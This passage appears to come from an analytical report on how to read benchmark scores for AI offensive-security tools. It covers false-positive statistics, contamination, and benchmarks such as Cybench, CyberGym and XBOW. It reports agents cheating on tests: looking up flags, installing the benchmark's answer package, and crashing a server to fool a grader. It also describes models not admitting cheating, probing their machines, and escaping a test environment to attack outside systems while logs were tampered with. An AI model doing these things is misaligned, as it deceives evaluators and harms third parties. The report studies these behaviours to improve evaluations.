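The strength of a claim of no false findings depends on how many findings somebody checked. If a share p of a tool's findings is false, the chance of seeing no false ones among n independent findings is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A record of no false findings in 60 is therefore compatible with a false discovery rate of about 5%. (The two-sided interval used earlier for exploit-finding rates would end at 6%.)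 To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a vendor needs about 300 checked findings, none of them false.

The rule also assumes that the findings are a fair sample of what the buyer will receive, that whoever checked them would have noticed an error, and that errors occur independently. The last assumption is doubtful when a program confirms the findings. A gap in that program, like XBOW's "javascript:" mistake, might let through no false findings among 300 and then 20 on the next website.

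A tool could also reach zero false positives by reporting nothing. The US standards agency NIST prevented this in a test for code analysers whose makers claim that every result is correct. Under NIST's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, one incorrect finding disqualifies a tool, but the tool must also give a definite verdict on at least 75% of the places it claims to handle, with a minimum of 100 such places.

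NIST tested two tools that analyse code mathematically, Astrée and Frama-C, on a collection of small C/C++ programs written for the purpose, and concluded that both met the criteria. Their output also exposed thousands of mistakes in the test's list of known errors, so an apparent false positive may be a mistake in that list. Their success shows that a claim of zero false positives can hold up in a demanding test, but it is not evidence for AI tools that attack whole websites.

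### Tests with harmless look-alikes

Measuring a false-positive rate in the strict sense requires harmless test cases, which should be hard to tell from real flaws. *Proof Not Promises*, by engineers at the payments company Block, criticizes most comparisons of code scanners for never including such "convincing non-bugs".

The best-known early test to include harmless code came from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, in 2015. Version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark has 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a flaw and 1,325 are harmless. In one harmless program, the code stores a visitor's input under one label and a fixed, safe value under another. It then retrieves the safe value and uses it in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both wrongly report that an attacker could inject a command, because neither tracks which value the code retrieved.

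OWASP's score is the true-positive rate (sensitivity) minus the false-positive rate. A tool with rates of 98% and 5% scores 93. A tool that flags everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Xiong and Zhang ran four conventional scanners on version 1.2, and the last column shows each scanner's overall true-positive rate minus its overall false-positive rate.

| Scanner | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Score |
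|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 60.3% | 28.8 |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 56.3% | 15.6 |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 51.9% | 1.0 |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 54.7% | 1.0 |

Joern has by far the lowest false-positive rate, but mainly because it flags very little. Both Joern and SonarQube, which flags nearly everything, are barely better than guessing. CodeQL has a far higher false-positive rate than Joern but better precision. The score exposes tools that simply flag very little or nearly everything, but it gives equal weight to the true-positive and false-positive rates, so it ignores how rare flaws are. The tool from the 10,000-place example would score 89, even though eleven of every twelve of its findings are wrong.

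Vendors soon disputed which cases were harmless. OWASP had classed some scripting flaws as harmless because an attacker would first have to control the visitor's cookies. Fortify, Burp and Arachni disagreed, and OWASP removed the cases in August 2015. Others argued that a tool should report badly written code even when nobody can exploit it, but OWASP counts such a report as a false positive unless the tool marks it as not exploitable. SonarSource's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* describes discarding 372 of 1,572 injection cases because the company disagreed with them or thought them irrelevant. On the remaining 1,200, its scanner had a false-positive rate of 1% and a score of 84. SonarSource gives reasons for the exclusions, but a vendor can influence its score by choosing which cases to count.

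Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* reports that the company's scanner found every flaw and flagged none of the 1,325 harmless cases. By the rule of three, that would put the false-positive rate below about 0.2%, but only for code like that in the benchmark. OWASP itself says that most of the benchmark's cases are considerably simpler than real applications. NIST had a related problem when it added artificial flaws to real programs for an exercise that lasted from 2018 to 2023. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) found that tools did not detect the added flaws at the same rate as existing ones, and it advises users to test tools on their own code.

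Newer benchmarks are designed to include more realistic harmless cases. *SastBench* (2026) combines known real flaws with filtered scanner warnings that it treats as approximately false. Some of those warnings could be real flaws that nobody has confirmed, and a tool that correctly reported one would lose points.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built its Deception Benchmark from purpose-written code. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 14,822 samples, of which 9,695 are scored, split roughly evenly between vulnerable and safe. In some pairs, a small fix makes one version safe, while in others the code is identical and only the surroundings differ, for example because a network rule blocks the attack. When AWS simply asked 12 models whether each sample was vulnerable, the models missed at most about 5% of the real flaws but flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. Their precision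 was 52–71%, compared with about 50% for flagging every sample.

Asking the models to prove that an exploit would work reduced false alarms but made the models miss more real flaws. GPT-5.4's false-positive rate fell from 81% to 10%, while the share of real flaws it missed rose from 1.5% to 34%. No model got both rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

These rates do not predict how many false alarms a finished product will raise. The models answered in a single step, without tools, so they could not test whether an exploit worked. AWS also discarded samples that leading models classified easily, which makes the safe code much more deceptive than typical code. Using a 10% false-positive rate from this test in the 10,000-place calculation would greatly exaggerate the number of false findings.

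The labels seem reliable enough for differences this large. A human review of 100 random samples found no errors, though by the rule of three, up to about 3% of the labels could still be wrong. AWS keeps the labels secret and mixes in 5,127 samples that don't count, so that vendors can't easily tune their tools to the test. OWASP publishes its benchmark with the correct answer to every case.

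## How answers to public hacking benchmarks leak into scores

Public answers are also a problem for capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmarks. Organisers usually take the tasks from past competitions, and contestants often post write-ups that explain the solution or even print the flag. An AI agent can then submit a correct flag without doing any hacking, and the scoring program counts it as a success because it only compares the flag with the right answer.

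### Four routes to an unearned flag

Suppose a contestant publishes a write-up of the CTF version of the web shop, which has its flag in order 1042. A model that later trains on the write-up may remember the flag, or at least the trick of changing the order number. Exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training is called contamination. A model that never trained on the write-up can still search the web for it during the test, which is called answer lookup. The organiser may also have left the flag where the agent can read it without attacking anything. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a task's configuration file. An agent can also guess the flag.

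Guessing hardly matters. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench logs tried to guess at least one flag, and no guess was ever right.

The other three routes need different remedies. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that keeping a benchmark private only stops models from training on the tasks themselves. A private task built around a published vulnerability may still be familiar to a model that trained on the public report. Lookups and exposed flags depend on what happened in a particular run, so a benchmark's makers can't vouch for a vendor's score. The vendor has to supply evidence from its own runs.

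An agent can also fool the scoring program without knowing any answer. One CVE-Bench task called for a specially formatted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. CAISI found that GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because the remedy is a better scoring program.

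### Old tasks against live competitions

A competition that is still running has no published answers yet. Lee, Bae and Yun of KAIST, a South Korean university, built a system that enters AI agents in such competitions (*CTFusion*, 2026).

Each account in a live competition appears as a team on a public scoreboard, so giving every agent its own account would distort the human teams' rankings. If the agents shared one account, the first correct flag would mark a task as solved for all of them, and the others could no longer try it. CTFusion therefore places a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agents and the competition. The proxy keeps a separate record for each agent, so a task that one agent has solved still looks unsolved to the others. It sends only the first correct flag for each task to the competition and checks later submissions itself. The human contestants see one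 extra team, but that team gets credit for every task that any of the agents solved.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. They entered five competitions in July and August 2025. For comparison, they used 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded (pass@3), and each attempt could cost about $3.

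On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and harness scored at least twice as high on the old tasks. The best combination, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA, solved 19.4% of the old tasks and 9.7% of the live ones.

Contamination would explain this pattern. The models' training data ended between April 2024 and early 2025. The old tasks and many of their write-ups were online before the cutoffs, while the live tasks appeared afterwards.

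But the live tasks may simply have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6, against 31.6 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues regard the two sets as broadly comparable, and the weights are a rough guide to difficulty. For example, all six combinations placed in UIUCTF, which had the highest weight of the five events, but two failed to place in CubeCTF, which had one of the lowest. These data don't show how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from contamination, and the researchers call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive".

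The low live scores are also out of date. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran autonomous agents on 17 new challenges during a live university competition. The strongest agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Its run cost about $96, or less than $6 per task, while Lee and colleagues allowed up to $9 per task over three attempts, so a bigger budget does not explain the better result. The ranking somewhat overstates the agent's ability because it comes from the best of 12 configurations in a single event, but it shows that fresh tasks do not always produce low scores.

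A vendor's result in a live competition also depends on the mix of tasks. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the tasks that were still hard for leading agents in mid-2026 included new mathematical cryptography, custom program logic and race conditions (flaws that depend on the exact timing of events).

### What web search adds to a score

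Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and reran it on the old tasks. Across three models attempting 180 tasks each, its success rate rose from 12.59% (68 solved) to 24.07% (130 solved).

The logs contained 71 lookups. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it followed a published write-up. In one case, the agent downloaded and installed the benchmark's own software package, nyuctf, which contained every flag in the benchmark, and had it print the flag for the task. If each of the 71 lookups produced a separate success, only 59 other successes remain, fewer than the 68 without web search, and lookups would account for the entire gain.

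However, the researchers had instructed the agent to begin every plan with a web search. They defend this by saying that human contestants also start by researching the type of problem. That is fair, but the instruction means the experiment shows how much lookup can add when an agent has to search, and provides little evidence of how often agents look up answers unprompted.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, provide better evidence on that point. They gave 22 recent models web access and 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, at first with no rule against looking up answers. The models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37%) involved cheating, which included web lookups and searches for the flag on the agent's own machine. NIST had earlier put successful lookups at 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. The two figures are not directly comparable because NIST's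 is a share of all logs, including failures, and comes from older models.

Subtracting every cheated pass can understate a model's ability. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks and cheated on 11 of them, which leaves a score of 8. After the researchers told it to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20 and cheated on none. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. These models often took a shortcut on tasks they could solve properly. A buyer who finds lookups in a vendor's logs should ask for a new run without them, since deducting points only roughly estimates the true score.

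Instructions reduced the cheating but did not stop it. With no rule against it, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks. A plain instruction not to cheat reduced this to 18.6%, and a threat of automatic failure with a list of forbidden actions reduced it to 8.5%. Even then, eight models passed at least one task by cheating, and a larger share of the cheating consisted of probing the agent's own machine.

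### Telling a model not to remember

Lee and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of memory by telling D-CIPHER, running without web search, to rely on its own reasoning and "not use any pre-trained knowledge" about the task. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved tasks fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%), a relative drop of 29%. They conclude that a significant part of the original score probably came from remembered solutions.

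That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. An instruction cannot turn off a model's memory, and the model may be unable to distinguish a remembered solution from a new one, so memory could account for some of the 35 remaining successes. The instruction may also have led the agents to use less ordinary security knowledge, which would explain part of the drop without contamination. The drop could also be due to chance. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

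The survey by He and colleagues misreports CTFusion's results as "71 memorization events detected" and a 29% drop in success "after removal". The 71 events were lookups during the test, and the drop followed an instruction that removed nothing from the models.

### Where recent models get their flags

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from four public benchmarks. They again used the D-CIPHER harness, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Their auditing system, CTF-Abacus, uses the log of each attempt to establish where the correct flag first appeared and whether the agent had attacked the target before that. Of the 1,435 attempts, the researchers excluded 47 as unusable and found a correct flag in 1,056 of the rest. The table shows where those flags came from. Some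 of its counts were calculated from percentages and combined totals in the paper.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning, as confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Visible in the environment without an observed attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked in the run's own context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

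Across the four benchmarks, 62% to 87% of flags had an observed attack behind them. When the researchers counted only those flags, every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but its totals fit only if they are percentage points. Overall, the success rate fell from 76% to 55% of usable attempts, a loss of 21 points, or 27% of the original score.

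This stricter score wrongly excludes the 115 flags that a model worked out in its reasoning. An agent that decodes an encrypted message without running a program has still solved the puzzle. Counting those flags brings the success rate back up to 64%.

The 151 visible flags are harder to judge. An agent might find a flag by running a standard command that lists the readable text in a program file. This could be the intended solution to an easy task, but on a harder one it could mean that the organiser forgot to hide the flag. Security researchers rechecked a sample of the verdicts and agreed with 93.5% of those that credited an attack, but only 86.7% of those that found none. The 151 may therefore include some legitimate solutions. Even so, reading a visible flag is poor evidence that an agent can break into a bank's website.

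The order of the models also changed. The rank correlation between the original and stricter scores was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The models probably changed places because their original scores were close. Deductions differed by only about five points from model to model, so the new order does not show that some models take more shortcuts than others. Deductions varied more by benchmark, averaging 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. A buyer should therefore discount a high InterCode score more than a high CTFTiny score, whichever model the vendor uses.

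Human reviewers judged that the model had recalled only 9 of the 127 flags that first appeared in its reasoning, so the number of unearned flags is a poor measure of how many were memorised. The figure of 9 may also understate contamination. If a model remembers a method from a write-up and then carries it out, the log looks just like that of an original attack, so some of the 770 flags in the first row may have depended partly on memory.

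Milner and colleagues describe two unearned flags in detail, and in both cases the test had broken down. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from the organisers' write-up on GitHub. This suggests an easy check for tasks that require a live target. The organiser switches off the target without telling the vendor, and any correct flag must then be unearned.

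Such a check needs a well-isolated test environment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a task that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

### What a buyer can inspect

Buyers probably won't find much of this information in a vendor's brochure. Angulo and colleagues had two coders review 41 published documents about AI tests, and no document addressed every route by which answers can reach a model. The coders often disagreed about individual questions, so the review's more detailed percentages are not very reliable. Buyers can ask for four kinds of evidence.

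A useful log contains every command and its output, in order, for failed attempts as well as successful ones. It can show an agent opening a write-up or reading a flag from a configuration file. A simple keyword search is not enough to find these cases. When Milner and colleagues tried one, it marked 28% of the flags with an observed attack and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell the two apart.

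AI reviewers do better, but they still miss copied answers. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an automated reviewer caught 29 of 38 cases in which an agent had copied an answer from a source, and wrongly flagged two of twelve honest solutions. Because it missed about a quarter of the copied answers, a clean result does not prove that a score is free of copying. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre's AI reviewers became much more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. A buyer should therefore ask for the intended solutions along with the logs, and have a person read at least the successful attempts.

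Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Logs also provide little evidence of whether a model memorized an answer, because it can recall one without running a command.

Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up answers on the web, but not from recalling memorized answers or finding exposed flags. CAISI's policy for cybersecurity tests allows approved websites and the installation of software packages, which agents often need for legitimate reasons. However, the agent in the CTFusion experiment got its flag by installing a package. A buyer who permits installations should at least block the benchmark's own package and check the log for what the agent installed.

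Isolation can fail against a capable model. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped from the test environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into other organisations' systems. Investigators found that the logs had been tampered with. The models were running with relaxed safety settings, and one incident doesn't show how common such escapes are, but it is a good reason to record network traffic on a machine that the tool can't reach.

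If a task first appeared after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have memorised it from that data. The buyer also needs the cut-off date for any later training by the vendor and the date the underlying vulnerability was published, which may be years before the task appeared.

Comparing scores on tasks from before and after the cut-off is a common test for contamination. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming problems. Before the cut-off, the models did better on problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. This association disappeared for later problems, as would be expected if the models had memorised answers. However, *Test of Time* (2025) found that questions built in different ways from the same source material can produce very different patterns over time, and it warns that the lack of a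 drop in scores does not rule out contamination. A drop can also mean that the newer tasks are harder, as in CTFusion.

An organiser can change how a task looks while keeping the flaw, then check whether the tool still succeeds. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 tasks from Cybench and InterCode that earlier models could already solve, testing 13 model configurations on up to 24 versions of each task. The success rate was 98.0% on the originals and 97.3% on versions with everything in the code renamed. It fell to 64.0% on versions with a mix of useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added, and to 28.4% on versions run through a tool that scrambles and compresses the code.

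Renaming had little effect, which shows that the models did not depend on recognising familiar names. They could still have remembered the method of attack, which stayed the same. The larger drops do not prove that the original scores relied on memory either. Almost 98% of the failures occurred because the agent used up its text allowance, which suggests that the altered code mainly made the tasks more work.

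Replacing the flag gives a clearer result than only changing the program without altering what it does, which can leave the old flag valid and let a model that has memorised it pass. If the organiser also plants a new random flag and the tool submits the old one, the tool must have memorised the old flag or found it somewhere other than the target.

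## What a score means once a benchmark is saturated or altered

A score can be of little use to a buyer even if the tool captured all of its flags legitimately. The benchmark may be saturated, meaning top scores are so close to the reachable maximum that they no longer separate systems. The vendor may also have run an altered copy of the benchmark, or tested a different product from the one it sells.

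### Cybench

Cybench appeared in August 2024 with 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. AI World reports that the hardest task took human teams nearly 25 hours and that an early Claude Sonnet model scored about 17% on the benchmark. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every challenge it tried, in all ten attempts at each.

Anthropic ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges because of "infrastructural constraints", so the score on the full set could be from 87.5% to 100%. It also found grading errors that had marked correct answers as wrong, so some older Cybench scores may be too low.

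Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100% on Cybench, to the nearest percentage point, but it was far behind Mythos Preview in the Firefox comparison described earlier. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative about leading models. A vendor that advertises 100% on Cybench in late 2026 has shown only that its tool can match a general-purpose model from early in the year on that benchmark.

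### When the maximum is below 100%

Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can be saturated well below 100%. Mistakes in the benchmark, such as a wrong problem statement, can make a task impossible or leave success to chance. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, a tool that scores 88 has failed only two tasks that it could have solved.

A score therefore needs to be compared with the highest achievable score. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports a score of just under half. If only 60–70% of ExploitGym's flaws are exploitable, as mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 69–81% of those it could have.

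### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) draws its benchmark tasks from 188 software projects. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes the tasks' four levels. At Level 0, the agent gets only the source code of the vulnerable program. Level 1 adds a written description of the flaw, Level 2 adds the original crash report, and Level 3 adds the repair and the fixed program. Most published scores are for Level 1.

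The top scores on CyberGym Level 1 rose quickly. When the benchmark launched in June 2025, the best combinations of agent and model scored about 20%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026. In September, Google published scores for several models, and Build Fast with AI lists four between 83.6% and 86.2%. Several companies now claim more than 90%.

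With 1,507 tasks, chance alone gives each score a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so the order of those four models is uncertain. The security company depthfirst argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill, because some of the remaining failures are caused by the test itself. Depthfirst has built its own internal benchmark and may have an interest in retiring this one, but Epoch AI independently reached a similar view. Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum score because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and it suspects even that is too high.

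Claims of scores above 90% don't establish what the maximum score is, because the scoring program can give credit for the wrong flaw. It runs the agent's input on the vulnerable program and on the fixed one, and records a success if only the vulnerable program crashes. But the fixed program may also repair other flaws, and the input may have triggered one of those. Ding and Wu give an example from HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text. The task concerned one type of font table, but the model GLM-5.3 crashed the program through a different part of the font code. It got credit because the fixed version also repaired that part.

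Ding and Wu took one complete GLM-5.3 run and examined every final answer that crashed the vulnerable program. Under the usual rule, GLM-5.3 scored 85.3%. Of its 1,286 successes, 89 appeared to involve a different flaw and another 10 had too little evidence to tell. Without those 99, the score falls to 78.8%.

Under this rule, an agent can also miss credit it has earned. If the repair was incomplete, an input that triggers the right flaw may crash both versions and score zero. This seems to have happened in up to 20 cases. GLM-5.3 would score 80.1% if every input that triggered the intended flaw counted, including those that also crashed the fixed program.

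The corrected scores are estimates, because an AI model made many of these judgments and nobody has independently checked them. The scores also cover only one model. If other models lost about as many points, their ranking would not change. But changing the scoring rule moved GLM-5.3's score by more than twice the gap between the four models in Google's list. An input that crashes a program through a flaw other than the reported one may still be useful to the program's owner, but it doesn't show that the agent can reproduce a reported flaw on request.

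The researchers also found inconsistencies in the materials of 338 tasks (22.4%). In 110 of them, the description and the repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the crash report. GLM-5.3 still passed 234 of the 338 under the usual rule, so 77.6% is not the maximum score. It passed 64% of the 110 mismatched tasks, compared with 90% of tasks without a known problem. The mismatch probably explains part of that gap, although the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

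*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), from the same research group, uses 920 tasks to cover the whole process from finding a flaw to repairing it. But a new benchmark may be saturated within months. *ExploitBench* (2026) came out in May, and by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100%.

OpenAI then tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 flaws from June to August 2026 in the same JavaScript engine, and Astra scored 39.0%. The original benchmark gives partial credit and the newer test does not, but this can't explain the drop, because a perfect score on the original already requires full code execution on every flaw. The newer flaws may be harder, and some may not allow code execution at all. Astra may also have seen some of the older flaws in training. OpenAI's result doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

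### XBOW's 104 web challenges

Many vendors of web testing tools quote a score on a set of 104 CTF challenges that XBOW commissioned from several penetration testing firms. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that XBOW gave the firms a list of vulnerability types to cover and let them design the challenges. They were new, so at first no model could have trained on them and no solutions were online.

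XBOW hired five professional testers with different levels of experience and gave each 40 hours. The best, Federico Muttis, had worked in the field for more than 20 years and solved 85% of the challenges. XBOW's tool also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The five people together solved 87.5%, so the other four added only about three challenges to Muttis's total.

This was a strong result for an AI tool in 2024, but the difference in time is easy to misread. The tool averaged 16 seconds per challenge, which suggests that it worked on many at once. The people had about 23 minutes per challenge, and some might have solved more with more time. The tool also did worse than Muttis on the hardest challenges. The test counted only captured flags, so it didn't measure false findings or report quality.

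XBOW published the challenges in November 2024. It included a marker string and asked AI developers to use it to filter the files out of their training data. Other vendors have since reported higher scores, but under different conditions.

| Tester | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's tool, 2024 | 85% | Unpublished challenges, no source code |
| Best of five people, 2024 | 85% | Same challenges, 40-hour limit |
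| Keygraph's Shannon | 96% | Source code provided, hints removed from it |
| Cobalt's agents | 99% | Special version tuned to the benchmark |
| 0sec's tool, one run | 43% | Unmodified copy, 39 challenges failed to build |
| 0sec's tool, 74 runs combined | 87.5% | Repaired copy, varying settings |

Shannon's 96% comes from Keygraph's *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark*. Keygraph gave Shannon each application's source code after removing comments, descriptive variable names and other hints. This made the test fairer for a tool that reads code, but a black-box tester would not have seen most of those hints anyway. Removing them therefore does little to make the 96% comparable with XBOW's 85%, and Keygraph says the two scores are not like for like.

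The "hint-free" label may also be overstated. According to *XBOW Analysis*, published by a competitor, pwnkit, Shannon achieved its result using the description supplied with each challenge. Results also depend on the model. Shannon's documentation names Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is much newer than any model XBOW could have used in 2024. Shannon's much weaker result in Escape's comparison came from a run on DeepSeek v3.2.

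Cobalt dismisses its own 99% score, which it reached by changing what its agents treated as a win. It argues that the challenges are artificial, with one planted flaw each, and never test whether a tool can get around access controls. The last claim is too strong, since Keygraph classes 25 of the 104 challenges as broken authorisation. But Cobalt is probably right that they are simpler than a large company's permission systems.

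The high scores don't mean that AI has mastered web hacking. BB Arena, which also offers challenges for AI training, reports in *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* that the best model it tested solved only 22 of 100 private challenges in November 2026. Each of its challenges requires four successive steps, so the gap between the scores reflects difficulty as well as secrecy.

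### Challenges that no longer start

The vendor 0sec reports in *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* that 39 of XBOW's 104 challenges failed to build on a clean machine in April 2026. Of these, 36 failed because Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had moved an old release's software packages to an archive, and the build instructions still pointed to the old location. 0sec competes with XBOW, but it names each failing challenge and its cause, so a buyer can check the claim by building the current public copy. XBOW may have repaired the files since.

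On the unmodified copy of the benchmark, 0sec's tool solved 45 of the 104 challenges (43%), or 69% of the 65 that started. On a repaired copy, it solved 91 (87.5%), but this total combines 74 runs with different settings and counts a challenge as solved if any run solved it. At the 69% rate, a single run on the repaired copy would have solved about 72, so much of the rise from 72 to 91 probably came from repeated attempts.

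The records behind a score can also disappear. 0sec published a black-box score of 91 out of 104, but the test logs it still holds support only 74. 0sec says it can no longer fully reconstruct the older score, but doesn't say that score was wrong.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A benchmark's list of correct answers may include flaws that do not exist. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 smart contract audits. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of it and concluded that four of the vulnerabilities labelled "high severity" could not be exploited.

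One supposed flaw would let an attacker drain deposits by pushing a subtraction below zero, so the result wraps round to a huge number. OpenZeppelin points out that the contract uses a version of the Solidity programming language that cancels the transaction if this happens. Another supposed flaw would let a customer cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation deletes the customer's address from the order, and the contract then rejects the second.

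A detection tool loses points for correctly ignoring these four flaws and gains points for repeating the mistakes. OpenZeppelin says the errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. Four of 120 vulnerabilities can move a score by at most 3.3 points, which could change the order of two close competitors but not explain a gap of 20 points. There may be more errors, because OpenZeppelin looked only at audits dated after August 2025, which the leading models were less likely to have been trained on.

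OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has a commercial reason to criticise a benchmark that could help its competitors. But its objections are technical and specific, and anyone who doubts them can test them by running the supposed exploits against the contracts.

### Which version took the test

A correct score on a sound benchmark may still come from a different version of the product than the one being bought. In the spring of 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons had used a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which made the difference harder to see.

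Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that the April version was 7 months ahead of the trend, compared with 3 months for GPT-5.5. The 90% confidence intervals overlap (3–13 months and 1–5 months), so the size of the lead is uncertain. Anthropic had disclosed in its report that outside testers assessed "an early snapshot", but a reader who saw only the scores could easily have missed this.

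Test settings can also change a score even when the model stays the same. Anthropic first reported a CyberGym score of 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, then revised it to 74%. In OpenAI's test on recent flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, but 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

Safeguards matter even more to a buyer of offensive-security AI. OpenAI switched off GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards for ExploitBench, but the version it launched refuses to write exploits that prove a vulnerability exists. A penetration testing tool built on that version could not write the kind of exploits that earned the 100% score. OpenAI planned to give approved defenders fewer restrictions, so the buyer needs to know which kind of access the vendor has. The same announcement lists ExploitGym scores under the name of Anthropic's Claude Fable, but according to a footnote, they come from Mythos,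 which has fewer safeguards.

### Why public benchmarks are still useful

David Slater, co-founder of the AI attack-testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that the company had concluded by late 2025 that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". This was premature for general models, since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored only 51% on CyberGym.

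A saturated benchmark can still expose a weak product. If general models solve all of the Cybench challenges they attempt, a commercial tool that solves half of them probably has a poor harness, an old model or safeguards that make it refuse. The test can reveal this before a buyer pays for a longer trial, and it is fairly cheap. Shannon's documentation lists a cost of about $1,600 for its run on all 104 XBOW challenges, and anyone with the same files and settings can repeat it.

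Public files also let outsiders find mistakes. Ding and Wu, OpenZeppelin and 0sec could examine the tasks because the benchmarks' makers had published them. A vendor's private benchmark may contain just as many errors, and its customers would have no way to discover them.

There is some evidence that benchmark scores reflect useful skills. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest code of 431 projects without hints. GPT-4.1 found 7 confirmed, previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22. The researchers say CyberGym scores correlate strongly with real-world discovery, but two models are far too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

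### What a usable score states

ExploitBench sets a good example by reporting separate results for the model in a standard harness, with coaching during the task, and in the vendor's own command-line tool. A buyer can then see how much the harness adds to the score. Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark, but gave all results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

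0sec proposes seven questions about any XBOW score, which cover the copy of the benchmark, repeated attempts, settings and failed builds. They don't ask about source code, or whether customers can buy the version that the vendor tested. For a regulated buyer, a usable score should come with the following information:

- the exact copy of the benchmark and any changes to its tasks
- the number of tasks attempted, and how the vendor counted those that would not start
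- what the tool received, such as source code, descriptions or login details
- the number of attempts per task and the rule for success
- the limits on time, steps and spending
- the versions of the product, harness and model, the safeguards in force, and whether customers can buy that combination
- who ran the test, who checked it, and where the logs are
- the date, and what general models scored on the same copy at that time.

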